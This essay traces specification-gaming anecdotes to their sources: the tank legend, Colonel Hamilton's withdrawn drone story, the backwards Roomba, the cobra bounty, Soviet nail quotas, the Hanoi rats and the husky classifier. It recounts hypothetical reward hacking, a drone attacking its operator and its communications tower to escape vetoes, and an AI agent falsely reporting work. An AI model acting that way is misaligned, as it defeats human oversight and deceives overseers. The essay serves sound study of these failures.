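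Researchers also train networks on cropped, flipped, lightened or darkened copies of their pictures so that the networks learn to disregard such changes. This helps if the changes are large enough. If the researchers shift each picture's brightness at random by up to 20, the tank pictures range from 50 to 130 and the forest pictures from 120 to 200, and the rule still works for nearly all of them. With a shift of up to 100, it would often fail. Either way, this protects the network only against differences the researchers thought of, and they would not have thought of the bubbles.

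Another argument concerns networks pretrained on a large, varied collection such as ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Few shortcuts work across so many subjects and cameras, and a network that already detects edges and shapes well is less likely to rely on average brightness when retrained on a few hundred pictures of tanks. This is probably the best reason to think that the exact failure in the legend has become rare, and the collections used for pretraining have become much larger since 2017.

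But a network that has learned more shapes can also find more shortcuts. Gidi Shperber described a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs, in which networks pretrained on ImageNet solved the task almost at once but failed on the organisers' validation pictures, because the kind of fish could be predicted from the boat. A large number of classes does not guarantee the absence of shortcuts either. Dietterich's data had 54 classes, and the photographers' routine gave each one its own bubbles.

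A heatmap, which serves the same purpose as Dietterich's saliency map, can show which parts of a picture a network relies on, if somebody looks at it. The map would highlight the sky if the network relied on the sky, and would spread over the whole picture, instead of concentrating on the tank, if it relied on average brightness. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe, who cited the tank story as a motive for their heatmap tool, tried it on a standard network and a picture of a tank. Covering the sky made little difference to the network's answer, but covering the treads did. That result is reassuring about the network they used, but it doesn't show how a network trained on the legend's biased photographs would behave.

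Asking the network to mark the tank's position, as in Null and Lobur's version, would also expose a rule based on average brightness. A shortcut next to the tank would be harder to expose this way, for example if the tanks were always parked beside the same kind of tree.

The most dependable check is still to test the network on pictures that somebody else took, as in the legend. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier, of a type older than today's networks, to recognise cars in ImageNet pictures and tested it on cars from PASCAL, another standard collection. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* treats this result as somewhat reassuring, because the classifier had clearly learned something about cars. It argues that datasets biased enough to make a system useless must be uncommon, because otherwise people would tell real examples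 instead of the tank story. But researchers who find such a fault before release may just retake the photographs and, as with other bugs, write nothing down. Bias can also go unnoticed for a long time, as it did with the MSTAR radar images, where years of near-perfect scores hid how much the classifiers relied on the background.

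## Stories that rest on one person's word, from the Air Force drone to the backwards vacuum cleaner

Investigators had to go back to the 1960s to find a possible origin for the tank story. The story of the drone that killed its operator is much easier to trace. A named officer told it at a conference in May 2023, two journalists published his words, and he withdrew the claim about ten days later.

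### What Colonel Hamilton said and withdrew

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a summit on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. He also led a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing autonomous drones, so listeners had good reason to think he would know about such a test.

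*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarises Hamilton's talk. By its account, a drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator, who sometimes refused permission. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation" and, a few sentences later, "It killed the operator." The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone began to destroy the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

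The heading over the drone story in Robinson and Bridgewater's report was a question about whether Skynet, the hostile computer network of the *Terminator* films, was already here. They remarked that the example might have come from a science fiction thriller but reported it as a test. Their next paragraph was about Matthew Brown, another US Air Force officer, who uses a series of openly fictional short stories about future wars to get decision-makers thinking about new technology.

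News outlets picked up Hamilton's story about a week after the summit. The Guardian (2023) reported on 1 June, citing Hamilton, that a drone had decided to "kill" its operator in a virtual test staged by the US military. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* described several simulations instead of one test, though it included the Air Force's denial. TweakTown's headline, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, suggested that a real person had died, and only the text below it mentioned a simulation. One widely shared tweet mentioned the simulation only in an attached screenshot.

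On 2 June the society added a correction to its report. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added, "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* dates the denial to Thursday evening, before the society's correction, while Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* dates Stefanek's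 statement to Friday.

The two explanations do not quite match. Stefanek said that Hamilton's comments seemed to have been "taken out of context", which would put the reporters at fault, whereas Hamilton said that he had misspoken. Hamilton's explanation fits the record better. The society had printed several connected sentences in which he described a training run, its result, a fix and a second result, and more context would hardly have changed their meaning. *When AI goes rogue*, a post on the blog Jabberwocking, called the change "very peculiar" because the talk had described training and a simulation with surprising results, while the correction included neither.

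Some doubt about the denial was therefore reasonable, but it is much more likely that no test took place. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned how much the headquarters press office would know about an obscure test at Eglin, perhaps run entirely on a computer. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and knew nothing more about where the thought experiment came from. However, Hamilton was the only witness, and his words, as printed, included no date, simulator or team. A secret test is possible, but no evidence for one remains now that he has withdrawn his account.

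Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who distrusted military AI. After the retraction, he said, they fell back on the idea that it could have happened (DefenseScoop, *What the Pentagon can learn*, 2023). The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the story false on 5 June, after an Instagram video had repeated it as fact (Tuquero, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, 2023).

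Most later writers have included the correction. Undark, a science magazine, describes the drone's attack and then explains that the simulation never ran, as do Stratton and Kehrt in The War Horse, a news site about military life. Few people, if any, seem to have published the story as fact in 2025 or 2026, although some may still tell it that way in unrecorded talks. The copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's report on Readwise, a service for saving articles, lacks the note of 2 June and so still presents the test as real.

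### What the thought experiment can support

Hamilton's claim that the outcome is plausible did not depend on the test, and simple arithmetic supports part of it. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, finds ten sites, and is ordered not to fire on three of them. If it obeys, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator first and then destroys all ten sites, it earns 100. The trainers might then subtract 50 points for killing the operator, which would reduce that plan's score to 50, less than the score for obeying. But the drone could still earn 100 by first destroying the tower that relays its orders, because that carries no penalty.

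The story makes sense only if the drone may fire whenever it has not received a "no", and always obeys a "no" that reaches it. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no-go". If the drone needed a "go" for every strike, it could not have fired at the operator without permission, and with the operator dead it would never have received permission again. If it could ignore a "no", it had no reason to attack the operator. The War Zone raised a similar question about whether the drone could rewrite its own limits. A designer who worked through the story would probably learn most from the firing rule, because it suggests requiring explicit permission for every strike, so that the weapon gains nothing by cutting off the person who gives it.

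The arithmetic also doesn't show that a machine would discover the plan. In reinforcement learning, a program usually has to try an action, or something close to it, before the reward can strengthen it. The simulation would have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, and the drone would have to hit one of them by chance during training and score more points afterwards. Many air combat simulations would have no reason to include the operator as a target. A system that plans from a description of its situation, as language models do in some safety tests, could arrive at the idea without first hitting a target by chance.

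The experts DefenseScoop interviewed doubted the report of a test but saw value in the thought experiment. Shanahan said that working through such a case gives the military ideas for preventing the outcome. He also said, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described", and argued that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like it. The review process is a reason to think that the Air Force would not field such a drone, but a weaker reason to think that a simulated drone could not misbehave, since developers run simulations partly to find such faults. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, made this point, saying the story showed "why we test in a simulation".

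Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who has written books on military AI, called the story a good thought experiment but had been sceptical of the original report. In his experience, learning programs surprise people by taking instructions literally or finding flaws in the reward, and rarely by understanding their situation and turning on whoever controls them. The drone could raise its score by exploiting such a flaw without understanding anything, but Hamilton's phrase "started realising" made it sound as though the drone had reasoned its way to killing its operator.

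Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said the thought experiment was an example of the department taking safety seriously. But Hamilton said it came from outside the military, so it mainly shows that one officer thought it worth repeating. It doesn't show that the department changed any system because of it.

A story like Hamilton's can illustrate a risk without misleading anyone. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) has a similar example, labelled "Scenario". A weapon is meant to reduce the enemy's presence, but its objective is to minimise the gunfire noise it detects, so it attacks construction sites and firework displays. Readers know at once that this is invented, and can argue with it. They could point out, for example, that the weapon would score better by disabling its own microphones, which would take less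 effort than bombing and make no noise.

A hypothetical can be judged on its reasoning alone, but an uncorroborated report needs a reliable witness. Hamilton's story started as a report and became a hypothetical, while Fredkin's question about the tanks seems to have started as a hypothetical and become a report. If Hamilton had presented his story as a hypothetical from the start, his warning would have been just as strong, and the Air Force would have had no reason to deny the story.

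### The vacuum cleaner, the Mars crew and Irpan's robots

Other stories also rest on one person's word, but their tellers have not withdrawn them. In November 2018 someone using the name Custard Smingleigh posted on Twitter about connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to move around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back.

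The technical part is believable. Hobbyists can control some Roombas from a computer, and the bumper covers only the front. The reward must have counted speed in either direction, or the machine would have had no reason to reverse. A program could also learn to drive backwards quickly by trial and error, even on a real machine in somebody's home. But a single post has no room for the code, the training time or a log of the runs, and readers can't tell whether a person writing under such a name was describing a finished project, improving on one or making a joke. Someone could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply, and a success would give the field a documented example, though it would not prove that the first Roomba existed.

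Lists of specification gaming examples tend to include the story of the Roomba that learned to drive backwards alongside published experiments. The entry looks just like one based on a paper, and readers have to follow the link to discover that the source is one post.

The story of the Mars mission planner comes from a comment on an internet forum. In the story, a program for planning a crewed mission produced a plan that killed two thirds of the crew. As with the drone, the basic idea is easy to check. Suppose a planner tries to minimise the supplies for a crew of six on a 900-day mission, and each person needs 5 kilograms a day. Keeping everyone alive takes 27,000 kilograms. If four of them die on day 200, the mission needs only 13,000. A planner whose objective counts supplies but not survivors would choose the second plan, unless a rule required everybody to come home.

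This calculation shows how such a plan could arise, but not that the commenter's program had this objective or produced such a plan. Using the story as an existence proof would require the program's name, its objective and the plan itself. The word "killed" also needs care in a short list entry, as it did in the drone headlines, because this kind of planner only produces a plan, which people can read and reject before anyone leaves Earth.

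Alex Irpan told the story of the robot arm and the falling table, along with two other stories, in a 2018 essay on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning. The arm's target was a point defined relative to the table, and the table was not fixed to the floor, so knocking it over moved the target.

Irpan's second story came from a talk by a researcher who wanted a simulated robot hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. At first the reward depended on how far the nail went in, and the robot punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. This story is probably the easiest of the three to trace, since a talk has an audience and often slides.

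In the third story, a colleague was teaching a program to cross a room, and it learned to leave the permitted area immediately. Leaving ended the attempt but carried no penalty. If, for example, each step loses one point and reaching the goal earns 50, an untrained program that wanders for 200 steps without finding the goal scores −200, while one that walks straight out after three steps scores −3. Anyone who has designed such a reward can confirm that it has this fault without knowing whether the colleague's program behaved as described.

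Irpan labelled all three stories second-hand. As a named researcher with relevant experience, he is a better source than an anonymous commenter, but he did not see the events, whereas the Roomba's owner did, if the post is true. A citation to "Irpan, 2018" alone looks like a reference to his own experiments, although the witnesses were a friend, a speaker and a colleague whom he did not name.

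## The cobra bounty and the Soviet nail factory

People who explain specification gaming to beginners often start with human examples, because anyone can follow them without knowing how a machine learns. In one common example, a colonial government pays for dead cobras and ends up with more cobras. In another, a Soviet factory meets its target for nails by making nails that nobody can use. Both stories are about perverse incentives, but neither has a primary source for the events usually described. The behaviour they illustrate is better documented, and several real cases could replace them.

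### The cobra effect

The German economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect in a 2001 book on mistakes in economic policy. Heissenberger (2013), in *Der Kobra-Effekt*, summarises the anecdote that gave Siebert's book its title. Colonial India has a plague of cobras, so the British governor offers a reward for each one killed. People breed cobras instead of hunting them. The governor finds out and withdraws the reward, and the breeders release their now worthless snakes, which makes the plague worse.

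That summary includes no city, year or governor's name. Later tellers supplied some of the missing details. *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty* (The Dish, 2012) quotes Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor who told the story on the Freakonomics podcast. He set it in Delhi, said the administration received too many cobra skins, and credited the scheme to "the British governor, or whoever". In *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024), the legend takes place in the 1800s, and the breeders release the snakes onto Delhi's streets. *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship* (Lucas and Fuller, 2018) describes a bounty on cobra tails. A tail would be poor proof that a snake was a cobra, so this detail may come from a documented bounty on rat tails in Hanoi.

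Several people have looked for a source without success. Bibek Debroy, an economist who chaired the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, wrote in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* that he had seen nothing to suggest the incident ever occurred. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, an Unintended Consequences blog post, asks readers to send in a primary source if they know of one.

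### What the colonial records contain

The fullest search is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society has reasons to want the story to be false, since it rescues snakes in India, campaigns against killing them and regards the story as a slur on Indians. But the article quotes dated documents, and some of its claims can be compared with other records from the period.

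In 1872 the Madras Presidency, which governed much of southern India, began paying two annas (threepence) for every venomous snake killed. It paid 18 shillings and sixpence for 74 snakes in March 1872, and £5,313 for 425,057 snakes in March 1873. Over the whole year it paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. On 28 May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras.

The cost alone could explain the cut. March 1873 accounted for a third of the year's spending, and a year at that rate would have cost nearly £64,000. But the Morning Advertiser, reporting the cut that September, added an allegation that "some of the natives used to breed cobras on purpose". The writer doubted this in the same sentence, because Madras had so much wild land that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited. The order is also evidence against the allegation. A lower reward would have discouraged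 breeders, but a government that suspected people of breeding cobras would be unlikely to have kept the reward only for cobras.

The rumour also spread to Bengal. A six-month trial there brought in only handfuls of cobras. A newspaper blamed the season, which began in November, and the reward of two annas, about an ordinary day's pay, for dangerous and uncertain work. Two years later an English local paper, the Driffield Times, reported that people had killed 82,391 cobras in Bengal in 1875, and repeated an insinuation that nine tenths of them came from back yards. Friends of Snakes Society calls the insinuation absurd, but the jump from dozens to 82,391 needs explaining. The society's suggestion that people catch far more snakes during the rains is probably right. A higher reward may also have helped, since a list published in 1878 gives four annas for Bengal.

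In April 1877 the Bombay government took up the rumour when it considered whether higher rewards for killing snakes would reduce deaths from snakebite. It noted that people had killed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri during the previous year, and decided that raising the rewards would be "simply to put a premium on breeding them". Its resolution named no breeder and cited no investigation. The claim was a prediction about incentives, so it belongs with hypotheticals such as the office-cleaning robot.

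Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people in Ratnagiri and nearby Satara were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's journal printed the answer as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. H. M. Phipson, the society's honorary secretary, thought such breeding "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity, and he doubted that anyone could breed the two local vipers without a carefully built snake house. He suggested that the rumours came from villagers who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Some people might also have briefly kept pregnant vipers and claimed for the newborn snakes. Phipson thought the government should encourage the egg collectors, and saw little or no harm in keeping the vipers.

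This reply was a letter giving Phipson's opinion, with which another naturalist, Mr Vidal, agreed, but the Friends of Snakes Society presents it as an expert investigation with an unequivocal result. The society's account also leaves out the end of the journal's note, which was less firm than the letter. It said that district officers often mentioned such rumours, and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better".

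### Whether breeding would have paid

Sir Joseph Fayrer, who headed the India Office's medical board, rejected the idea that people bred snakes for the rewards. In November 1891 he wrote that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay", because they take so long to grow. The subject came up again in March 1892, in the discussion after a lecture that he published as *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India*. W. B. Beatson, a retired army surgeon, said that rewards led people to keep and breed snakes. Fayrer repeated that it would not pay, and Beatson replied that he had heard of people doing it. Neither man described a case he had seen.

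Friends of Snakes Society gives Fayrer's opinion extra weight because he wanted to kill snakes and still thought breeding implausible. But he also wanted the government to pay rewards, so he had a motive for dismissing an objection to them. His argument also assumes that a breeder had to raise each snake to full size, whereas Phipson's villagers expected a reward for hatchlings. By Fayrer's own account, a cobra lays 20 to 30 eggs. At two annas per hatchling, somebody who found a nest could earn 40 to 60 annas without breeding any snakes, which was 20 to 30 days' pay at the wage reported from Bengal.

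Fayrer's lecture also included official returns, which show how differently the rewards worked across provinces. These are the figures for 1890, with the average cost per snake calculated at 16 annas to the rupee.

| Province | Snakes killed | Rewards paid (rupees) | Annas per snake | Human deaths from snakebite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombay | 406,092 | 7,136 | 0.3 | 1,075 |
| Bengal | 41,115 | 3,742 | 1.5 | 10,534 |
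| Punjab | 29,941 | 4,313 | 2.3 | 834 |
| North-West Provinces and Oudh | 24,083 | 2,902 | 1.9 | 5,798 |
| Central Provinces | 1,554 | 565 | 5.8 | 1,041 |
| Madras | 0 | 0 | none | 1,424 |

Bombay, where officials had worried about breeding, accounted for about 80 percent of the snakes killed in British India that year, but it paid on average less than a third of an anna for each. At that rate, a breeder would have needed about seven snakes to earn two annas, so snake farming looks like a poor business. The average may be low because some snakes earned nothing, and broods of newborn vipers could have inflated the count.

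The number of dead snakes also seems to have been a bad measure of success. Madras paid for no snakes in 1890 and had one of the lowest death rates, about one person in 25,000. Bengal, which paid for 41,115, lost one person in 6,731. Provinces differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the rewards were useless. But The Spectator had already concluded in August 1889 that rewards for killing snakes and wild animals were not reducing the number of deaths. The bounties probably failed because people could kill hundreds of thousands of snakes without making villages much safer, which could happen even if nobody farmed snakes.

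### A missing scheme and some likely cheating

People may have cheated on other snake bounties, even though there is no record of the Delhi scheme. In 1892 Fayrer complained that officials were wasting money on harmless snakes. Friends of Snakes Society notes that he also recorded corruption in earlier wildlife bounties, including officials who falsified records or paid inflated claims. Keeping eggs until they hatch is a mild form of gaming too, even though Phipson approved of it. Many of those hatchlings would have died in the wild, so handing them in reduced the danger by less than the official count implied.

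The society says it has found no contemporary documentation of cobra breeding operations, but there is at least one published claim of snake breeding. In *Modern India*, an American travel book from 1905, Curtis cited official figures showing that rewards for snakes and wild animals together came to $33,270 in 1901–02, compared with an average of about $36,000. Curtis attributed the fall to the discovery that "certain enterprising persons" had been breeding snakes, and added that claimants would now have to show that their snakes had been wild.

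This is weak evidence, because Curtis named no place, official or breeder, and a fall of about 8 percent hardly needs a special explanation. Some of his figures also can't be right. He gave the reward as a dollar a snake, but at that price the rewards for the 69,668 snakes destroyed that year would have come to more than twice the total for all animals.

A member of Parliament named Rees made a similar claim in 1907, in a question to John Morley, the Secretary of State for India. According to Hansard (1907), the official record of Parliament, Rees said the rewards encouraged professional snake charmers to breed venomous snakes. Morley answered that the rewards usually cost no more than £200 a year across India, and did not mention breeding. That was about 3,000 rupees, compared with 19,004 in 1890. The drop could reflect a crackdown on breeders, or provinces losing faith in the rewards, as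 Madras apparently had.

So a few people may have bred snakes for money, most likely snake charmers, who already kept them. But there is no sign of a trade big enough to increase the number of snakes, and there is no mention in these records of breeders releasing their snakes, which is how the usual story ends.

Delhi then belonged to the Punjab, which paid two annas a snake according to the 1878 list, so people there could probably claim some reward. Nobody has produced evidence of a special scheme for the city, its cancellation or its cobra farms. The search has limits, since Friends of Snakes Society lists no records from the administration of Delhi or the Punjab. On present evidence, the Delhi story is apocryphal, and the rumour behind it is about 150 years old.

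### The nail factory and the giant nail

In the usual version of the nail story, Moscow sets a factory's target by number of nails, and the factory makes huge quantities of tiny ones. When Moscow changes the target to weight, the factory makes a few enormous nails. The story appeals to people who design rewards because the revised target fails as badly as the original. The revised reward also fails in Irpan's second-hand story of the robot hand that threw its hammer.

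The economics of the nail story make sense. Suppose a factory receives 1,000 kilograms of wire, and its machine makes 100 nails a minute whatever their size. The wire would make 500,000 nails of 2 grams or 20,000 nails of 50 grams, so a manager with a target for numbers would choose the small ones. A manager with a target for weight would choose the large ones, and in both cases the choice wouldn't depend on what builders need. Either size would yield 1,000 kilograms of nails, but the large ones would take only 200 minutes to make, while the small ones would take 5,000.

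The single giant nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil, reportedly on page 5 of issue 5 for 1954, though some people date it to about 1960. A worker asks who needs such a nail. The manager replies that this doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled its plan at one stroke. The American writer Paul Craig Roberts later recalled in a memoir a famous cartoon in which two cranes hold up the nail while the manager receives the Order of Lenin. He may have been remembering the same cartoon with added details, or a different one.

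In 1957 Newsweek printed a version without the joke. It described a nail factory at Kuibyshev, a city on the Volga now called Samara, whose manager beat his quota by making only small nails. When the Construction Trust reported a shortage of large nails, planners changed the quota from number to weight, and he made only large ones. He had never made medium nails, because they didn't help him meet his quota.

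Newsweek's report names a city and a customer, so a historian could look for the factory's records. But the passage, as people quote it, gives no manager's name, date or source. The report also appeared three years after the reported date of the cartoon. Newsweek may have described a real factory that Soviet humorists were exaggerating, or it may have reported a joke as news. People who tell the giant nail story as fact are confusing Newsweek's large nails with the nail in the cartoon. In a book on social problems, the sociologist Myles Kelleher wrote that a factory judged by numbers would produce pinlike nails, and he identified the giant nail as a cartoon.

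### What Soviet targets did to production

The nail factory is unconfirmed, but economists have collected many other cases of the same problem. Alec Nove, a historian of the Soviet economy, described steel sheet that was too thick because planners set its target in tons. A mill making sheet half as thick would have to roll twice the area to earn the same credit. Nove reported that glass was too heavy and paper too thick for similar reasons, and that lorries made pointless journeys to meet targets in ton-kilometres, which multiply the weight of a load by the distance it travels.

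*Planning Problems in the USSR* describes another case, in which a factory at Tambov avoided switching to better models of chemical equipment because they were lighter and the plan measured output by weight. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories made heavy chandeliers to meet targets in tons and oversized sofas because they were the easiest way to meet targets in roubles. Nove called many of the examples "semi-anecdotal", so they don't show how much of Soviet output was distorted. But they involve named products, and some come from a head of government, so they are much better supported than the cartoon.

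Managers had strong reasons to put the target first. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites earlier research that found a factory director who missed the monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary. Harrison also writes that industrial targets were usually in roubles at fixed prices, while targets for food and timber were in weight or volume. If so, a nail factory whose quota changed from number to weight would have been atypical, although Nove's examples show that planners did set some industrial targets in tons.

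Harrison's own subject is a different problem, false reporting. Russian had a special word for it, *pripiski*, meaning fictional goods added to a report. A manager who reports nails that don't exist is lying about meeting the target, unlike one who technically meets it by making only tiny nails. Meyer Kron's memoirs describe a Russian factory that reported falsely by labelling cut pieces of leather as finished shoes. In the study of AI agents described earlier, GPT-5 Mini's fake database program was closer to false reporting than to making tiny nails.

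The Soviet archives contain far more evidence for this kind of cheating. After a secret decree in July 1946, courts held 160 trials for false reporting between October 1946 and June 1947. In the first four months prosecutors charged 249 people, and the courts convicted 242 and sentenced four to death. Communist Party investigators examined 101 complaints from 1943 to 1962 and considered 88 of them substantiated. These counts include only people who got caught. Former Soviet officials whom Western researchers interviewed described small deceptions as routine but large ones as dangerous and rare. A supplier that reported goods it had not made also had to keep its customers quiet, and they needed those goods to meet their own targets.

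Harrison's best-known case involved both gaming and lying. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in Riazan province, promised very large increases. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, which raised deliveries immediately but left fewer animals for later years. Officials also counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed between provinces, and reported future deliveries as if they had already happened. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Riazan would be a good replacement for the nail factory in teaching, because it has names, dates and a clear goal that the slaughter defeated.

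### The rats of Hanoi

The best replacement for the cobra story comes from French colonial Vietnam. In the 1990s, the American historian Michael Vann opened a file in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence on the destruction of animals in Hanoi. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that its 100 to 120 sheets recorded how many rats people had killed each day from about March or April to July 1902. The total was 500 on the first day and 700 on the second, and later daily totals passed 20,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112 for 21 June.

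The sheets contained little explanation, so Vann spent about six years looking for memoirs, medical records and other files in France and Vietnam. The French had built modern sewers in Hanoi, and rats bred in them without predators. The French also feared that rats arriving by ship and train would bring plague from China. The administration paid for dead rats, including a one-cent bounty for members of the public. Officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked people to bring only the tails.

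After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They investigated further and found villages where people were farming rats, and a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from across northern Vietnam. Paying for whole carcasses would have stopped people from cutting off tails and letting the rats go, but it would not have stopped the farming or the trade.

Rats are also far more practical to farm than cobras. According to The Week, a pair can breed five times a year and have seven to fourteen young per litter, which gives 35 to 70 tails a year. Cobras take years to mature and lay eggs about once a year. A rat without a tail can still breed, so a farmer could hand in the tails and keep the animals.

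The Hanoi case is therefore evidence for the first half of the cobra story, in which people produce the pest to collect the reward. There is less evidence that the infestation was worse at the end. The Week states that Hanoi had more rats when the scheme ended than when it began, but the daily totals count only dead rats, and Vann's interview includes no estimate of the population. Saigoneer describes the paper trail as incomplete.

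The reports of farms also came from colonial officials, who may have been as ready to suspect the local people as their British counterparts were. But the French officials reported farms they had found, whereas the Bombay government only predicted breeding. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann draws a moral that economists usually leave out, calling the episode a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful".

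### The pigs of Fort Benning

The other common replacement comes from Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, where feral pigs were damaging equipment and crops. A bounty programme paid hunters $40 for each pig's tail. Unintended Consequences quotes the summary of *Effectiveness of a bounty program for reducing wild pig densities*, a study that followed pigs in two areas of the base from June 2007 to February 2008. Hunters killed 1,138 pigs across the base, at a cost of $57,296 including administration, or about $50 a pig. Over the same period, the density of pigs rose by 23 to 130 percent, and the number of young pigs per adult female roughly tripled, rising by 191 to 219 percent.

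The researchers proposed two hypotheses, neither involving fraud. Hunters may have put out so much bait that the pigs had more to eat and bred faster. They may also have targeted pigs that were easy to kill or made good trophies instead of those whose deaths would have slowed population growth most. The summary reports that the population grew during the bounty but mentions no similar area without one, so some of the growth might have happened anyway.

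Fort Benning is therefore nearly the reverse of Hanoi, because researchers measured more pigs at the end but did not report that anyone had cheated to get the money. It is a good example of a policy that may have made a problem worse, and of a payment per tail that took no account of which pigs mattered. Readers could easily mistake it for a case of people deliberately exploiting a loophole, but it is a poor example of that. The blog Unintended Consequences points out that anyone could buy 30 pounds of smoked pig tails online for $55, and says somebody probably tried to claim the bounty with them. It cites no case of this, and smoked tails would presumably have been hard to pass off as fresh.

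## Image and medical classifiers whose real histories were more ordinary

Like the pigs of Fort Benning, four classifiers that lecturers often mention alongside the tank story are real cases that can easily be used to prove the wrong thing. Retellings tend to leave out an ordinary detail, for example that the researchers planted the fault themselves, or that a second model trained on similar pictures did not share it.

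### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wrote in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", referring to the one that told wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the picture. They had built LIME, a tool that explains a classifier's individual answers. Given a picture, LIME hides different patches, records how the answer changes, and marks the patches that affected it most. They wanted to know whether such explanations help people notice a bad classifier, so they needed one whose fault they already knew.

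For the 2016 paper "Why Should I Trust You?", Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Their classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features, which came from an early layer of a neural network that Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

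The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky with snow for a wolf. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same pictures with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

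The study had no control group that looked again without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same ten pictures twice. The researchers also acknowledged that the sample was small. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 out of 27 is hard to explain by a second look alone.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a typical retelling, published in 2017 by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk. Nikolaychuk leaves out that the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. He also calls the classifier a neural network and says the dogs were on grass, although the researchers had specified only that the huskies had no snow behind them. Calling it a neural network is partly excusable, because Ribeiro and his colleagues once did so themselves when they described their results.

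The same paper also contains an unplanned example. It used a popular collection of posts from online discussion groups, which researchers use to test text classifiers. A classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0 percent right on held-out posts, but only 57.3 percent, not far above chance, on a separate set of texts about religion. This was partly because it relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", that happened to be more common in one group. When the researchers removed many such words by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6 percent on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0 percent on the separate texts.

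A researcher who looked only at the held-out test would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. Paid online workers with no expertise in machine learning usually chose the better one after seeing LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this kind of fault on the same collection.

### The horses and the copyright tag

The watermark story describes a real accident, but only one of the two models involved made the mistake. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that computes statistics from small patches of a picture and feeds them to a simple classifier. The pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object.

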